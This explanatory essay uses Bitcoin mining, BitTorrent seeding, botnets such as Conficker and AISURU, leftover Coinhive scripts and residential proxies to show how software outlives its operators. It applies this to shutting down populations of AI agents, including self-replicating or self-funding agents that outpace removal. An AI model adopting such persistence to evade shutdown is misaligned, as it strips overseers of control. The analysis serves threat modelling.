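# Why software keeps running when no one is in charge: willing participants, neglect, and what each means for shutting down AI agents

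## How a system can survive without anyone in charge

Most software has an operator, a company that runs it on servers it owns or rents, and the service ends when the company switches those servers off. Some systems have no such operator. They run as thousands or millions of copies on machines that belong to many different people, and a few have kept going for years with nobody in overall control. Bitcoin, the digital currency, is the best-known example. Some computer worms have also kept running after their makers lost interest. Researchers now ask whether large populations of AI agents could last in the same way, and how anyone would stop them.

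A Bitcoin miner runs a room full of computers day and night and pays for the electricity because the network rewards the work with new coins. Nakamoto's 2008 paper, *Bitcoin*, set out a design in which no central party has the power to issue coins or to admit and dismiss machines. Machines can leave and rejoin whenever their owners like, and the others keep running when one miner quits.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading in late 2008, still runs on home computers whose owners have never heard of it. Its makers lost control of most of the copies within months and later abandoned them, so the copies make no money for anyone. They keep running because nobody has removed them. Six years after defenders cut Conficker off from its makers, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, still found nearly a million infected machines.

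Neither Bitcoin nor Conficker has a single off-switch. Bitcoin runs on machines controlled by many different owners, who each want to keep them on. A copy of Conficker needs no outside instructions to keep running, and the owner of each infected machine would have to notice the copy and remove it.

A *host* is a machine or account that runs one copy of a system, and the *host owner* is the person or organisation able to stop that copy. *Willing participation* means the host owner knows the system is running and has a reason, paid or unpaid, to keep it running. *Neglect* means the copy keeps running although the host owner has no reason to want it, because the owner does not know about it, does not care or cannot remove it.

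### Networks with and without a centre

Bitcoin is a peer-to-peer network. Camarillo (2009), in *Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture*, a document for the Internet Architecture Board, defines such a network as one whose members pool their own computing power or storage to provide the service, with each machine both giving and requesting help. Some of these systems still have a central part, such as the server where Napster, an early file-sharing service, kept its index of everyone's files. Engineers call a peer-to-peer system "pure" only if it can lose any single machine and keep working.

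*Mining* is the work that keeps Bitcoin's record of payments in order. Computers on the network gather recent payments into a block, then race to find a number that gives the block a valid "hash". A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and a valid one begins with a set number of zeros. Finding the number takes a huge amount of trial and error, but checking it takes only one calculation. The owner of the winning computer receives new coins and any fees attached to the payments.

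People also run peer-to-peer software without pay. In BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, users who are downloading a file send each other the pieces they already have. A user who has the whole file and keeps uploading is called a *seeder*. In *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, which describes the system's design, Cohen (2003) writes that many users leave as soon as their download finishes, although it is polite to keep uploading for a while.

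A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without their owners' consent, usually through a security flaw. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) describes how the Conficker worm does this. It enters a vulnerable computer, installs itself so that it will survive a restart, contacts a changing list of internet addresses for updates, and continues to spread.

Infected machines that obey a distant operator form a *botnet*, and the computer that sends them orders is the *command server*. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) reports that defenders could easily shut down early botnets once they had found the command server. Botnet designers' responses included adopting peer-to-peer methods, in which infected machines pass orders to one another. Hilt, McArdle and colleagues write in *Uncleanable and Unkillable*,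 a technical brief from the security company Trend Micro, that defenders have to clean the machines in such a botnet one at a time.

The same brief describes Hajime, a botnet that appeared in 2016 and whose machines find one another through the protocol BitTorrent uses to connect its users. A laptop sharing files over BitTorrent and a hijacked home router can therefore run much the same networking code. A network's architecture can explain why it has no central point of failure, but we can't tell from it whether the owners want the software on their machines.

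Defenders can also use a *sinkhole*, a harmless server that takes over the addresses infected machines contact for instructions. It blocks the operator's orders and can log where the requests come from, but it leaves the infection in place. The Avalanche platform, for example, provided command servers for 20 families of malicious software. Authorities in about thirty countries took it down on 30 November 2016 and seized 39 servers, according to Ireland's cyber security agency, the NCSC. Many copies of the software kept running after the police removed the people in charge, and more than five years later Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) still listed Avalanche infections among those contacting sinkholes.

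### Counting copies

Two numbers determine how long a population of copies lasts. The *replenishment rate* is the number of new or restarted copies per unit of time. The *removal rate* is the share of running copies that stop per unit of time. If *N* is the number of copies running this week, *a* the number added each week and *r* the share removed each week, then

*N* next week = *N* + *a* − *rN*

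Suppose a system has 10,000 copies, and each week 5% are removed and 500 are added. The removals and additions cancel out, so the population stays at 10,000, even though the average copy runs for only about 20 weeks and some 93% of the original copies are gone after a year. At 12,000 copies, removals would rise to 600 a week while additions stayed at 500, so the population would drift back down. It always settles at *a* ÷ *r*, where *a* is the number of copies added each week and *r* is the fraction removed. In this example, that is 500 ÷ 0.05 = 10,000.

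The table shows three ways somebody might try to end this population: stopping the additions, deleting 9,000 copies at once while additions continue, and doubling the removal rate while additions continue.

| Weeks later | Additions stop | One sweep deletes 9,000 copies | Removal doubles to 10% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 13 | 5,133 | 5,380 | 6,271 |
| 26 | 2,635 | 7,628 | 5,323 |
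| 52 | 694 | 9,375 | 5,021 |
| 104 | 48 | 9,957 | 5,000 |

When the additions stop, the population loses 500 copies in the first week and 475 in the second, and it has halved by the fourteenth. The decline keeps slowing because each week's 5% loss comes from a smaller population, and the expected count takes about three and a half years to fall to one. The sweep cuts the population to 1,000 immediately but has much less lasting effect. New copies still arrive at 500 a week, while only 50 of the remaining 1,000 drop out in the first week, and the population is back above 9,000 within a year. Doubling the removal rate cuts the population in half and keeps it there.

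Cohen reports that in file sharing, the number of seeders for a newly published file rises, peaks and then falls exponentially once the first rush of downloaders is over. Seeders leave throughout, and after the rush too few newcomers arrive to replace them.

A population can also last a long time without replenishment if removal is slow. In the median country that Asghari and colleagues studied, Conficker infections fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, about 6,300 of 10,000 copies would remain after a year with no additions.

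The table is based on 500 new copies arriving from outside each week, whatever the population size. When copies make further copies, replenishment instead rises and falls with the population. If every 100 copies produce six new ones each week while five stop, the population grows by 1% a week. A sweep that deletes nine-tenths of the copies also cuts replenishment by nine-tenths, and the population needs more than four years to recover. If every 100 copies instead produce 50 new ones a week, recovery takes about six weeks. Sweeps can therefore be nearly decisive when copying is slow, but they become nearly useless as it speeds up.

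*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI agents that could replicate themselves. To survive, according to the paper, agents must start new instances faster than other parties take instances down. This condition does not determine how large the population could become, but no population can grow without limit. A worm runs out of vulnerable machines, and agents that pay for their own computing would eventually run short of paying work.

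### Who sets the two rates for AI agents?

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and accounts such as a cloud login. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it runs for. At present the principal usually supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. Qu and colleagues consider such an agent trivial to shut down, because the principal only has to stop the process or revoke the agent's credentials.

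That holds for one agent with an attentive principal. An *agent ecosystem* consists of many AI agents, run by many parties, that interact through shared networks, sites and markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of agents inside several organisations that are linked across organisational boundaries and to the open web. Moltbook, a discussion site built for agents, had more than 167,000 of them when researchers examined it for *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), and later more than 2.8 million, though people may have written some of the posts.

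Every agent on such a site can have a working off-switch without there being one that stops them all. Each principal controls only their own agents, much as each miner controls only their own machines. Closing the site would end the conversation there, but the agents would keep running wherever their principals had put them.

Principals also die, lose passwords and forget. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction about agents that operate on blockchains, imagines a principal who dies while the agent goes on trading and paying its own bills. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it, even decades later, by topping up its wallet, which counts as replenishment in the bookkeeping above. The story is speculative, but it requires only an agent whose running costs get paid whether or not anyone remembers it, with no malice or escape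 from a laboratory.

Other researchers treat the prospect as a safety problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies intersect, calls agents that nobody can shut down "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" and warns that fully autonomous agents could cause severe harm. Experts differ widely on how likely AI systems are to escape everyone's control, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report.

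Anyone who wants to stop a population of agents needs to know who or what determines how fast agents are added and removed. Imagine 10,000 agents that run scams. If principals run them for profit, new agents will arrive for as long as the profit lasts, and deleting the existing ones will work about as well as the sweep in the table. If the agents are leftovers on forgotten accounts, nobody will replace them, and the hard part is finding the accounts and someone with the authority to close them. If the agents rent new servers with their own earnings, the outcome depends on whether defenders can remove copies faster than the agents start them. An investigator couldn't distinguish these cases just by counting agents, because in all three the count could stay near 10,000 from one week to the next.

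## Telling willing participation from neglect

To tell willing participation from neglect, an investigator has to find out what the host's owner knows and whether they have a reason to keep the copy running. It doesn't have to be a good reason, and it can be money, belief in the project or a free service in return.

Some neglected copies run on machines whose owners want them gone but can't remove them. Host owners can, by definition, stop a copy, but removing it is harder. The owner of an infected router can always unplug it, but that also cuts off their internet connection, so without a tool to clean the router, they will probably plug it back in.

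Willing participants don't all care about the system they run. Some want it to exist, like a person who keeps uploading a rare recording so that others can get it. Others run it only for the money, like a miner who would switch to another digital currency if it paid better. Cutting the payment drives away the miner but not the person sharing the recording. It doesn't affect unaware owners either, because they were never paid.

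The two definitions don't cover someone who is unaware of a copy they would be glad to have, such as a file-sharer who has never noticed that the program keeps uploading but would approve. This isn't neglect, because the person has a reason to want the copy, but they would become a willing participant only once they were told about it.

### Robustness, secrecy and coercion

A system can last for decades because of its technical design, neglect by the owners of the computers it runs on, or both. *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how US and European authorities cut infected Windows computers off from the operator of Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet. The peer-to-peer design helps explain how the operator kept control for so long, but not why owners left the infection in place. Any owner who wiped their computer would have removed that copy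 of Sality, regardless of the state of the rest of the network.

Secrecy often causes neglect. Botnet operators, for example, hide their software from computer owners, who would remove it if they found it. But a company can also forget a server in full view in its own data centre. Willing participants keep secrets too. Someone who shares films illegally may know exactly what the program does and hide it from their internet provider.

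A coerced owner knows about the copy and wants it gone, but someone has threatened them with something worse if they stop it. The threat gives them a reason to keep it running, so a loose reading of the definition would count them as willing. A better reading counts only reasons that would remain without the threat. Warning coerced owners achieves nothing, because they already know about the copy, and it will run until someone deals with the person making the threat.

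### The informing test

A copy depends on neglect if the host owner would stop it after being told about it and given an easy way to do so. This is the *informing test*, and some companies have in effect carried it out on their own servers.

Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, counted "comatose" servers, which had shown no network, user, memory or processor activity for at least six months. At companies that had taken no action against them, about a quarter of physical servers and about 30% of virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server) were comatose. The companies had stopped using these machines but kept paying for their electricity. Nobody had hidden the machines or broken into them.

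Koomey and Taylor followed four facilities from 2014 to 2015, after a monitoring tool had shown managers how many idle servers they had. The share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8%. Industry-wide improvement is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because 23% of servers were comatose at the facilities first measured in 2015. But the sample is small, and the companies had agreed to be monitored and stood to save money. Still, most of the idle servers seem to have kept running only because nobody with authority over them knew they were idle. An AI agent left on a company account after its principal has moved on could keep running for the same reason.

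Home computers have given less encouraging results. By 2010 some internet providers had begun warning customers whose machines belonged to a botnet and offering them help online. Dark Reading's *Bots Hard To Kill* reports that the providers could not make customers pay attention to the warnings or clean their machines. A provider can't distinguish an owner who knows about an infection and does nothing from one who wants the software, since the copy keeps running in both cases. But the owner who does nothing should not be classified as a willing participant, because they get nothing from the copy.

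Some owners also appear indifferent because the test wasn't carried out properly. The owner needs an easy way to stop the copy, and reinstalling Windows can take an afternoon. If half the owners do nothing after being warned that they need to reinstall, we can't tell how many were indifferent and how many gave up.

Whether an owner is a willing participant can depend on what they have been told. BitTorrent programs commonly keep uploading after a download finishes, so a user who leaves the program open becomes a seeder by default. Some users know this and approve, and others have never thought about it. Users who might not mind learning that the program is still uploading might object if they learned that strangers can find out what they are sharing. *I Know Where You are and What You are Sharing* (2011), a study of how outsiders could track people's movements and file-sharing, relied partly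 on anonymised data from people who had not given consent. One reason was that informed users might stop using BitTorrent or Skype, which would have distorted the measurements. A count of seeders therefore doesn't measure how many would keep seeding if they understood the risks.

### The withdrawal test

The *withdrawal test* is whether the copy would stop if the host owner no longer had a reward or reason for running it. If it would, willing participation was keeping it running. A neglected copy would keep running because it didn't depend on a reward.

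Coinhive supplied website owners with a script that mined Monero, a digital currency, on visitors' computers while they read the page. Some owners installed it as an alternative to advertising. Criminals also broke into other people's sites and added it there to collect the proceeds themselves. When Coinhive closed in March 2019, a large number of people lost this reward at once, because the script could no longer earn anything.

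Many copies of the script stayed in place. The security company Malwarebytes blocked more than 200,000 requests to Coinhive the day after it closed and still blocked about 50,000 a day in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Coinhive is gone, but crypto-jacking goes on* (2019). The security researcher Troy Hunt acquired Coinhive's old web address in 2020 and began logging the traffic. His *I Now Own the Coinhive Domain* reports that in 2021, two years after the closure, browsers were sending it as many as 3.63 million requests a day, and more than 100,000 people a day were visiting pages that tried to load the script.

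Hunt's logs listed more than 41,000 web domains as the source of these requests, but that figure overstates the number of sites with the script in their own code. When Hunt inspected one of the most frequent domains, he found no trace of Coinhive. A researcher who had studied such attacks suggested that an infected router was adding the script to pages as they passed through. Researchers took a more direct measure in a smaller study, reported by Sophos, another security company. They revisited 2,770 sites that had once run mining scripts. About 99% had stopped mining, but 11.6% of those the researchers checked by hand still contained Coinhive scripts trying to reach dead servers.

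Coinhive's mining ended almost everywhere, whatever the site owners wanted, because the script could not work without the company's servers. The script itself remained until somebody deleted it. An owner who installed it for money in 2018 and had forgotten it by 2021 had moved from willing participation to neglect without doing anything. The withdrawal test can give the wrong answer about such an owner's past. Because the script outlasted its reward, it looks like neglect from the start, even though the owner installed it for the reward.

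People can also stay for a while out of habit. A miner may leave the machines on for a month after they become unprofitable, and an observer who checked in the first week would wrongly conclude that the miner wasn't running them for money. The test needs to run long enough for owners to notice that the reward has gone and respond.

Leftover copies can still do harm. Hunt pointed out that he could run any code he liked on all the pages that requested the old script. He used this to show visitors a warning, with a link to an explanation for the site's owner. A criminal who had acquired the same address could have stolen passwords.

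The informing test and the withdrawal test work best together. If owners would keep a copy after learning about it but remove it once the payments ended, they are willing participants motivated by money. If they would remove it on learning about it, and no payment is keeping it there, the cause is neglect. If either step would end the copy, that suggests the owner accepted a reward without understanding what they were agreeing to. If neither would, the owner may be a committed supporter or may not care, and someone has to ask them which.

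### Different layers, different reasons

A working botnet as a whole fits neither definition, because the owners of infected devices usually know nothing about it, while its operators know about it and make money from it. The classification has to apply to each *layer* of the system, meaning each group of people whose action or inaction keeps some part of it running.

AISURU, a botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices, shows why this distinction matters. Security researchers at XLab noticed it in August 2024, when it attacked the services that distribute the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Their account, *Botnets never die* (APNIC, 2025), reports that AISURU went quiet in September after they exposed it, then returned for profit with one new version in October and another in late November. The operators advertised on the messaging service Telegram, where they posted measurements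 of attacks of one to three terabits per second. Some of the new versions could also relay other people's internet traffic.

The publicity hadn't changed anything for the owners of the infected devices, because few of them would have read a technical report about AISURU and most had no way of knowing that it concerned them. The operators came back because they could still make money from the many devices that were still badly secured.

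AISURU later involved more people. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that by October 2025 it had spread to at least 700,000 devices, and its operators were renting them out to companies that sell access to home internet connections. The operators could also earn a commission each time they forced an infected device to install one of these companies' programs. The programs' makers often say that they require the user's full consent, but the criminal controlling the device could give that consent, so a record of it did not show whether the owner had agreed.

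In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized infrastructure belonging to AISURU and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators had identified two suspected administrators. But KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that several other botnets had already emerged and were competing for the same vulnerable devices. The seizure affected the people who had chosen to run AISURU but did little to change the neglect of the device owners, which a new operator could exploit.

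Coinhive also had more than one layer of hosts. The website carried the script and the visitor's computer did the mining, so there were two owners whose consent might matter. The security researcher Scott Helme proposed that Coinhive should load only on sites whose owners had proved that they wanted it, for instance by placing a particular file there. Coinhive replied in February 2018 that this wouldn't work, because an attacker could register their own site, run the miner on it and embed that page invisibly in somebody else's site. Even a perfect check would have shown only that the website's owner was willing, and the visitors, who paid for the electricity, would still have needed to be asked.

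### Paid and hidden proxy software

A *residential proxy* sends a paying customer's internet traffic through somebody else's home connection, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. Companies use them to compare prices or collect data from websites, and criminals use them to hide. The people who supply the connections include willing participants, unaware victims and many in between.

In January 2026 Google and several partners took action against IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks, which advertised more than 6.1 million internet addresses. The Hacker News (2026) describes several ways devices joined it. Some cheap television boxes came with the software already installed. IPIDEA also paid app developers for each download of an app that contained its code, and Google found about 600 Android apps that connected to the network. So did 3,075 Windows programs, some disguised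 as Windows Update or a Microsoft file-storage tool. IPIDEA also openly offered apps to people who wanted to earn "easy cash" from spare bandwidth.

iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that most users did not know their devices belonged to the network. But when Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the security company Infoblox, studied traffic to many proxy networks, they could not determine how much of the use was intentional. At one provider, users had to go through three documents from two companies to find a real description of the arrangement.

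People who sign up for payment don't earn much. In *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective*, Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues ran eight bandwidth-sharing apps for up to seven and a half months. Seven paid a total of $53.54, or about 30 cents per gigabyte. The eighth gave free use of a VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address. The companies had promised uses such as helping "verified and authentic businesses", but some of the traffic went to dating apps, probably in connection with fraud, and some appeared to come from phishing campaigns.

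Probably few of the users who are paid know about this. In a survey of US consumers by the security company Gen, 17.2% of respondents said they were using an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth, but only 8.8% could correctly identify how residential proxies work (Corrons and Rubín, 2026, *Your IP, Their Traffic*). Even if everyone who understood proxies used such an app, nearly half of the apps' users would not have understood them. When the survey explained the practice, 76.5% of all respondents said they would be concerned about it.

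Concern expressed in a survey is weaker evidence than what Koomey and Taylor's companies actually did with the servers, because some worried users would keep the app anyway. But the survey suggests that many paid participants would give the mixed result described above, leaving if they received an honest explanation or if the payments ended. They know they are running the app and why they installed it, so they meet the definition of willing participation, though their willingness depends partly on a misunderstanding.

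People can also forget what they agreed to. Sutter (2026), in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*, found proxy code in 2,058 of 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions. A viewer may accept a prompt while setting up a fish-tank app and never think about it again, and the television can keep carrying strangers' traffic for years. The viewer knew something about this on the first day, but anyone classifying the case three years later should record that the viewer has forgotten.

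A single program can have both kinds of host. Grass, a proxy service, rewards its users in digital currency, and many people install it for that reason. Sundvall and Brunsdon note reports that it also came pre-installed on a brand of television box whose buyers knew nothing about it. Grass's chief executive denied any connection with the boxes and said people seemed to be trying to take advantage of Grass. If so, someone other than the boxes' owners was receiving the rewards for these copies. The withdrawal test concerns only the owner's reward. Ending the payments might persuade whoever loaded the boxes to stop loading new ones, but it would give the buyers no reason to remove the program.

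On an office or university network, it may be unclear who the host owner is. More than 65% of Infoblox's cloud customers had devices that contacted proxy networks in 2026, and education was among the sectors with the heaviest use. Sundvall and Brunsdon suggest that many students may be knowingly selling access to the network. A student who does this is a willing participant, but the university, which runs the connection and could block the traffic, may not know about it. The student is the host owner for the copy on the laptop, and the university is the owner for the connection, so an investigator should apply the tests to both.

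### Validators and other indifferent carriers

Ethereum, a large blockchain, depends on *validators*, machines whose owners lock up a deposit of digital currency and earn rewards for checking transactions and adding them to the shared record. Anyone who pays the fee can also store a small program, called a *smart contract*, in that record. Validators routinely process these contracts, and their owners don't need to know what any particular contract is for.

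The Kimwolf botnet, a variant of AISURU, infects Android television boxes and other devices. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version was already running in February 2026, a month before the authorities seized the botnet's infrastructure. This version kept its address book on Ethereum, where the police couldn't seize it as they would an ordinary server. The owners of the television boxes were victims, and Kimwolf's operators wanted the botnet to survive. Ethereum's validators had nothing to gain or lose from its survival, but they kept its address book available as a by-product of running the blockchain.

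These validators are willing participants in Ethereum, but it is less clear whether they are willing participants in Kimwolf, since most have probably never heard of it. A validator's owner who learned about the address book could refuse to include Kimwolf's new transactions in the blocks their own machine proposes, but another validator could include them in the next block. The owner couldn't delete the existing entries from everybody else's copy of the record. To stop carrying Kimwolf's data altogether, they would have to stop validating and give up an income that has almost nothing to do with Kimwolf.

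The withdrawal test has the same difficulty. If Kimwolf's operators stopped paying fees, they could no longer update the address book, but the last version would remain available as long as Ethereum kept running. Validators don't need each contract to keep paying, because their rewards come from the system as a whole. A harmful program can therefore benefit from willing participation in a much larger and mostly harmless system.

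People are not indifferent to everything they carry, at least when they can choose it. *Secure Incentivization for Decentralized Content Delivery* (2018) reports a survey about a proposed service that would pay people to store and deliver files from their own computers. About 51% said they would take part, and most were willing to serve films, television or news, but only 11% would serve adult content. Because the service was hypothetical, respondents may have been more selective than they would be with real money on offer. Validators have less choice, because they get the contracts as a bundle.

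### The cases by layer

In the table, "probably" marks an answer inferred from the owners' interests, where no direct measurement supports it.

| Case and layer | Attitude | Would they stop it if informed? | Would it stop if their reward or reason went? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISURU: owners of infected devices | Unaware | Probably, if cleaning is easy | No, they receive no reward |
| AISURU: operators | Want it for profit | No, they already know | Probably |
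| Coinhive before closure: site owners who installed it | Paid | No, they already know | The mining would, but the script might stay |
| Coinhive after closure: owners of sites that still had the script | Unaware or forgetful | Probably | No, scripts remained two years later |
| Coinhive before closure: visitors whose computers mined | Mostly unaware | Probably | No, they received no reward |
| Proxy apps: people who signed up for payment | Paid, often without understanding the use | Some would, since most people surveyed were concerned | Probably, after a delay |
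| Proxy code hidden in apps or television boxes: device owners | Unaware | Probably | No, somebody else receives the money |
| File-sharing: people who seed deliberately | Want it | No, they already know | Yes, if they stopped caring about the file |
| File-sharing: people who seed by default | Unaware or unconcerned | Depends on what they hear | No, they had no particular reason |
| Comatose servers: companies | Forgetful | Mostly, with a fall from 34% to 8% in a year | No, they get nothing from the servers |
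| Kimwolf's data on Ethereum: validators' owners | Paid by the blockchain, indifferent to the contents | Probably not, as they would have to leave Ethereum | Only if Ethereum's own rewards ended |

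## Persistence through willing participants

Bitcoin's software pays the miners who run it. They respond to prices that anyone can look up, so we can estimate when a particular miner will leave. BitTorrent's software doesn't pay seeders, and their reasons for running it are harder to see.

### When mining pays

A mining machine makes guesses at a steady speed, its *hash rate*, and on average it earns the same share of the network's rewards as it contributes of the network's guesses. The owner's expected profit for a day is

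profit = (*h* ÷ *H*) × *B* × *p* − *E* × *c*

Here *h* is the machine's hash rate, *H* is the whole network's hash rate, *B* is the number of bitcoins the network pays out in a day, and *p* is the price of a bitcoin. *E* is the electricity the machine uses in a day, and *c* is the price of electricity. An owner who cares only about money runs the machine while the result is positive. *Dynamic User Competition and Miner Behavior in the Bitcoin Market* (2025), a theoretical paper, applies this rule moment by moment, so a miner operates whenever the expected reward exceeds the running cost and suspends operation otherwise.

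The Bitcoin network's hash rate in late November 2026 was about 1.04 million petahashes per second, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A petahash is a thousand trillion guesses. The network is designed to produce 144 blocks a day. Each pays 3.125 new bitcoins, and users' fees were adding only 0.61% to that. The total comes to about 453 bitcoins a day, or 0.000436 bitcoins a day for each petahash per second. *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) reported that the price fell below $42,000 on 5 December. At $42,000, a miner would earn $18.31 a day for each petahash per second.

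In *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, Belov (2026) reports a record-low hashprice of $19.04 for the following day and compares two Bitmain machines. The newer S21 XP makes 270 trillion guesses a second and uses 87.48 kilowatt-hours a day. The older S19K Pro makes 120 trillion guesses a second and uses 66.24 kilowatt-hours a day. At $18.31 per petahash and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the newer machine earns $4.94 a day and its electricity costs $4.37, leaving 57 cents. The older machine earns $2.20 and its electricity costs $3.31, so its owner loses $1.11 every day it stays on.

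The newer machine breaks even when electricity costs about 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the older one at about 3.3 cents. Many miners pay a rate between these. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 companies that supplied nearly half of the network's computing power. Their median cost was 4.5 cents for electricity alone and 5.55 cents with other running costs included. At 5.55 cents, the newer machine would make a profit of about nine cents a day.

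*An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) puts the price of the best machine in mid-2017 at $2,400, which would take more than eleven years to recover at 57 cents a day. But an owner can't get that money back by switching the machine off, so the purchase price has little effect on whether people stop mining, though it does affect whether they start.

### What happens when some miners leave

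If a tenth of the machines switch off, each remaining machine guesses as fast as before, and each guess is as likely to succeed, so for now the remaining owners earn the same amount. But the network makes fewer guesses, so blocks arrive about every 11 minutes instead of every 10.

The software makes the correction after every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days but in this case takes nearly 16. It compares the actual time with the target and lowers the *difficulty*, a measure of how many guesses a block takes on average, by a tenth. Blocks then arrive every ten minutes again. The remaining nine-tenths of the machines now share the full daily payout, so each earns 11% more for the same electricity. If a third of the network left, the pay of the rest would rise by half, and if half left, it would double.

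The adjustment worked in both directions in November 2026. Blocks took 11 minutes 1 second on average in the period that ended on 14 November, so the difficulty fell by 9.13%, which raised the pay for a given amount of work by 10%. Computing power then came back, and blocks sped up to one every 9 minutes 18 seconds. On 27 November the difficulty rose by 7.61%, which removed most of the gain.

These adjustments change how many bitcoins miners earn, but miners pay for electricity in ordinary money. The price fell from $81,287 to $64,115 during the first of those periods, according to BTC Mining Markets, so earning 10% more coins offset less than half of the loss. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that by 5 December the price had halved in a month, after US officials and technology companies called for faster upgrades to encryption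 because of advances in AI. Belov cites an estimate that the next adjustment would cut the difficulty by 6.59%. The table shows how that cut, or a much larger departure of miners, would affect the two machines if the price stayed at $42,000 and electricity at 5 cents.

| Situation | Daily pay per petahash per second | Newer machine's daily profit | Older machine's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
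| Early December 2026 | $18.31 | $0.57 | −$1.11 |
| After a 6.59% cut in difficulty | $19.60 | $0.92 | −$0.96 |
| After a third of the network leaves | $27.46 | $3.04 | −$0.02 |

A 7% rise in pay increases the newer machine's profit by 61%, because the electricity bill stays the same. The older machine loses money even after a third of the network has gone. Owners with old machines and expensive power therefore tend to leave first, and their departure gives everyone else a stronger reason to stay. If an authority shut down a third of the world's mining machines, pay for the other two-thirds would rise by 50%.

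The protection is weaker against a sudden mass departure because the software schedules adjustments by counting blocks, not days. If nine-tenths of the machines stopped at once, blocks would arrive about every 100 minutes and the next adjustment would be 140 days away. The remaining miners would earn no extra coins in the meantime, and the price might fall as users waited for their payments to go through. For comparison, the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61%* (2026) that a chance gap of 98 minutes between blocks on 26 November was the longest since July.

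Bitcoin's code also halves the reward of new coins per block every 210,000 blocks. The reward started at 50 coins and has halved four times, and the next halving is due in 2028. At December 2026's price, with the same network and fees, that halving would turn the newer machine's profit of 57 cents a day into a loss of $1.89 a day. For the machine to be profitable again, the price or the fees would have to rise, or enough miners would have to leave for the rest to earn more. Each halving is in effect a partial test of what happens when the reward is withdrawn, and so far enough miners have stayed each time to keep the network going.

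### Why miners are slow to enter and slow to leave

Prat and Walter built a model that predicts the network's computing power from the price of bitcoin. They measure a miner's pay as

*P* = *R* ÷ *Q*

where *R* is the dollar value of a block's reward and *Q* is the network's total hash rate. An investor values a unit of computing power at the pay it should bring in over the future minus the electricity it will use, with later sums discounted because money now is worth more than money later. The investor buys if that value is at least the price of the hardware.

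Every purchase adds to *Q*, which lowers *P* for everyone, so pay has a ceiling. When a jump in the bitcoin price pushes pay up to the ceiling, miners buy new machines, which keeps pay from rising further. The ceiling falls over time as manufacturers make better machines.

Exit works differently because mining machines can't do anything else, so when mining pays badly nobody wants to buy them. Imagine a machine that uses $2 of electricity a day, which nobody would buy unless they expected it to earn $5 a day. If it earns $3.50, no new miners enter and no existing miners leave. Prat and Walter call the gap between $2 and $5 a range of inaction. Because of this gap, the number of miners is steadier than the price, which can fall a long way before miners switch off their machines.

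Their model accurately forecast the network's computing power, including on data they had not used to calibrate it. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Prat and Walter (2021) also found that miners had spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment. For simplicity, the 2018 model assumes that owners never switch machines off. That was reasonable when the network was growing almost continuously, but it makes the model's success much weaker evidence about why miners leave than about why they enter.

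The past year offers better evidence on miners leaving. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that the difficulty peaked in October 2025, had fallen by about 20% by mid-June 2026, and had recovered most of that loss by October. In late November the hash rate was still about 8% lower than a year earlier. 品傳媒 reports that this was the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021, and that the analysis company Glassnode attributes it to the lower bitcoin price and low pay for mining.

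Some miners kept running at a loss. In March 2026 the digital asset manager CoinShares estimated their share at 15–20%, the news site ForkLog reports. They may have expected the price to recover, or had contracts that committed them to buying power. They also had a reason to wait for competitors to quit first. Pay per petahash rose from $29.15 to $31.84 a day that month, and Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026) attributes the recovery partly to a 7.76% cut in difficulty. That cut alone would have raised pay by about 8% for anyone still running.

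### Leaving for AI

A mining machine has no other use, but its building and grid connection can serve other businesses. AI companies need large amounts of power quickly, and miners already have it. To be worth continuing, mining must therefore earn more than its running costs plus what another tenant would pay for the site, so an owner can have reason to stop mining while the machines are still profitable.

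Few Bitcoin mining companies had moved into AI when the University of Cambridge surveyed them in 2024. Respondents were using 98% of their power capacity for Bitcoin, although the researchers already described AI computing as a way for miners to diversify. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported that the big mining companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) describes multibillion-dollar agreements signed by Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf. Hut 8's AI contracts alone came to $26.6 billion.

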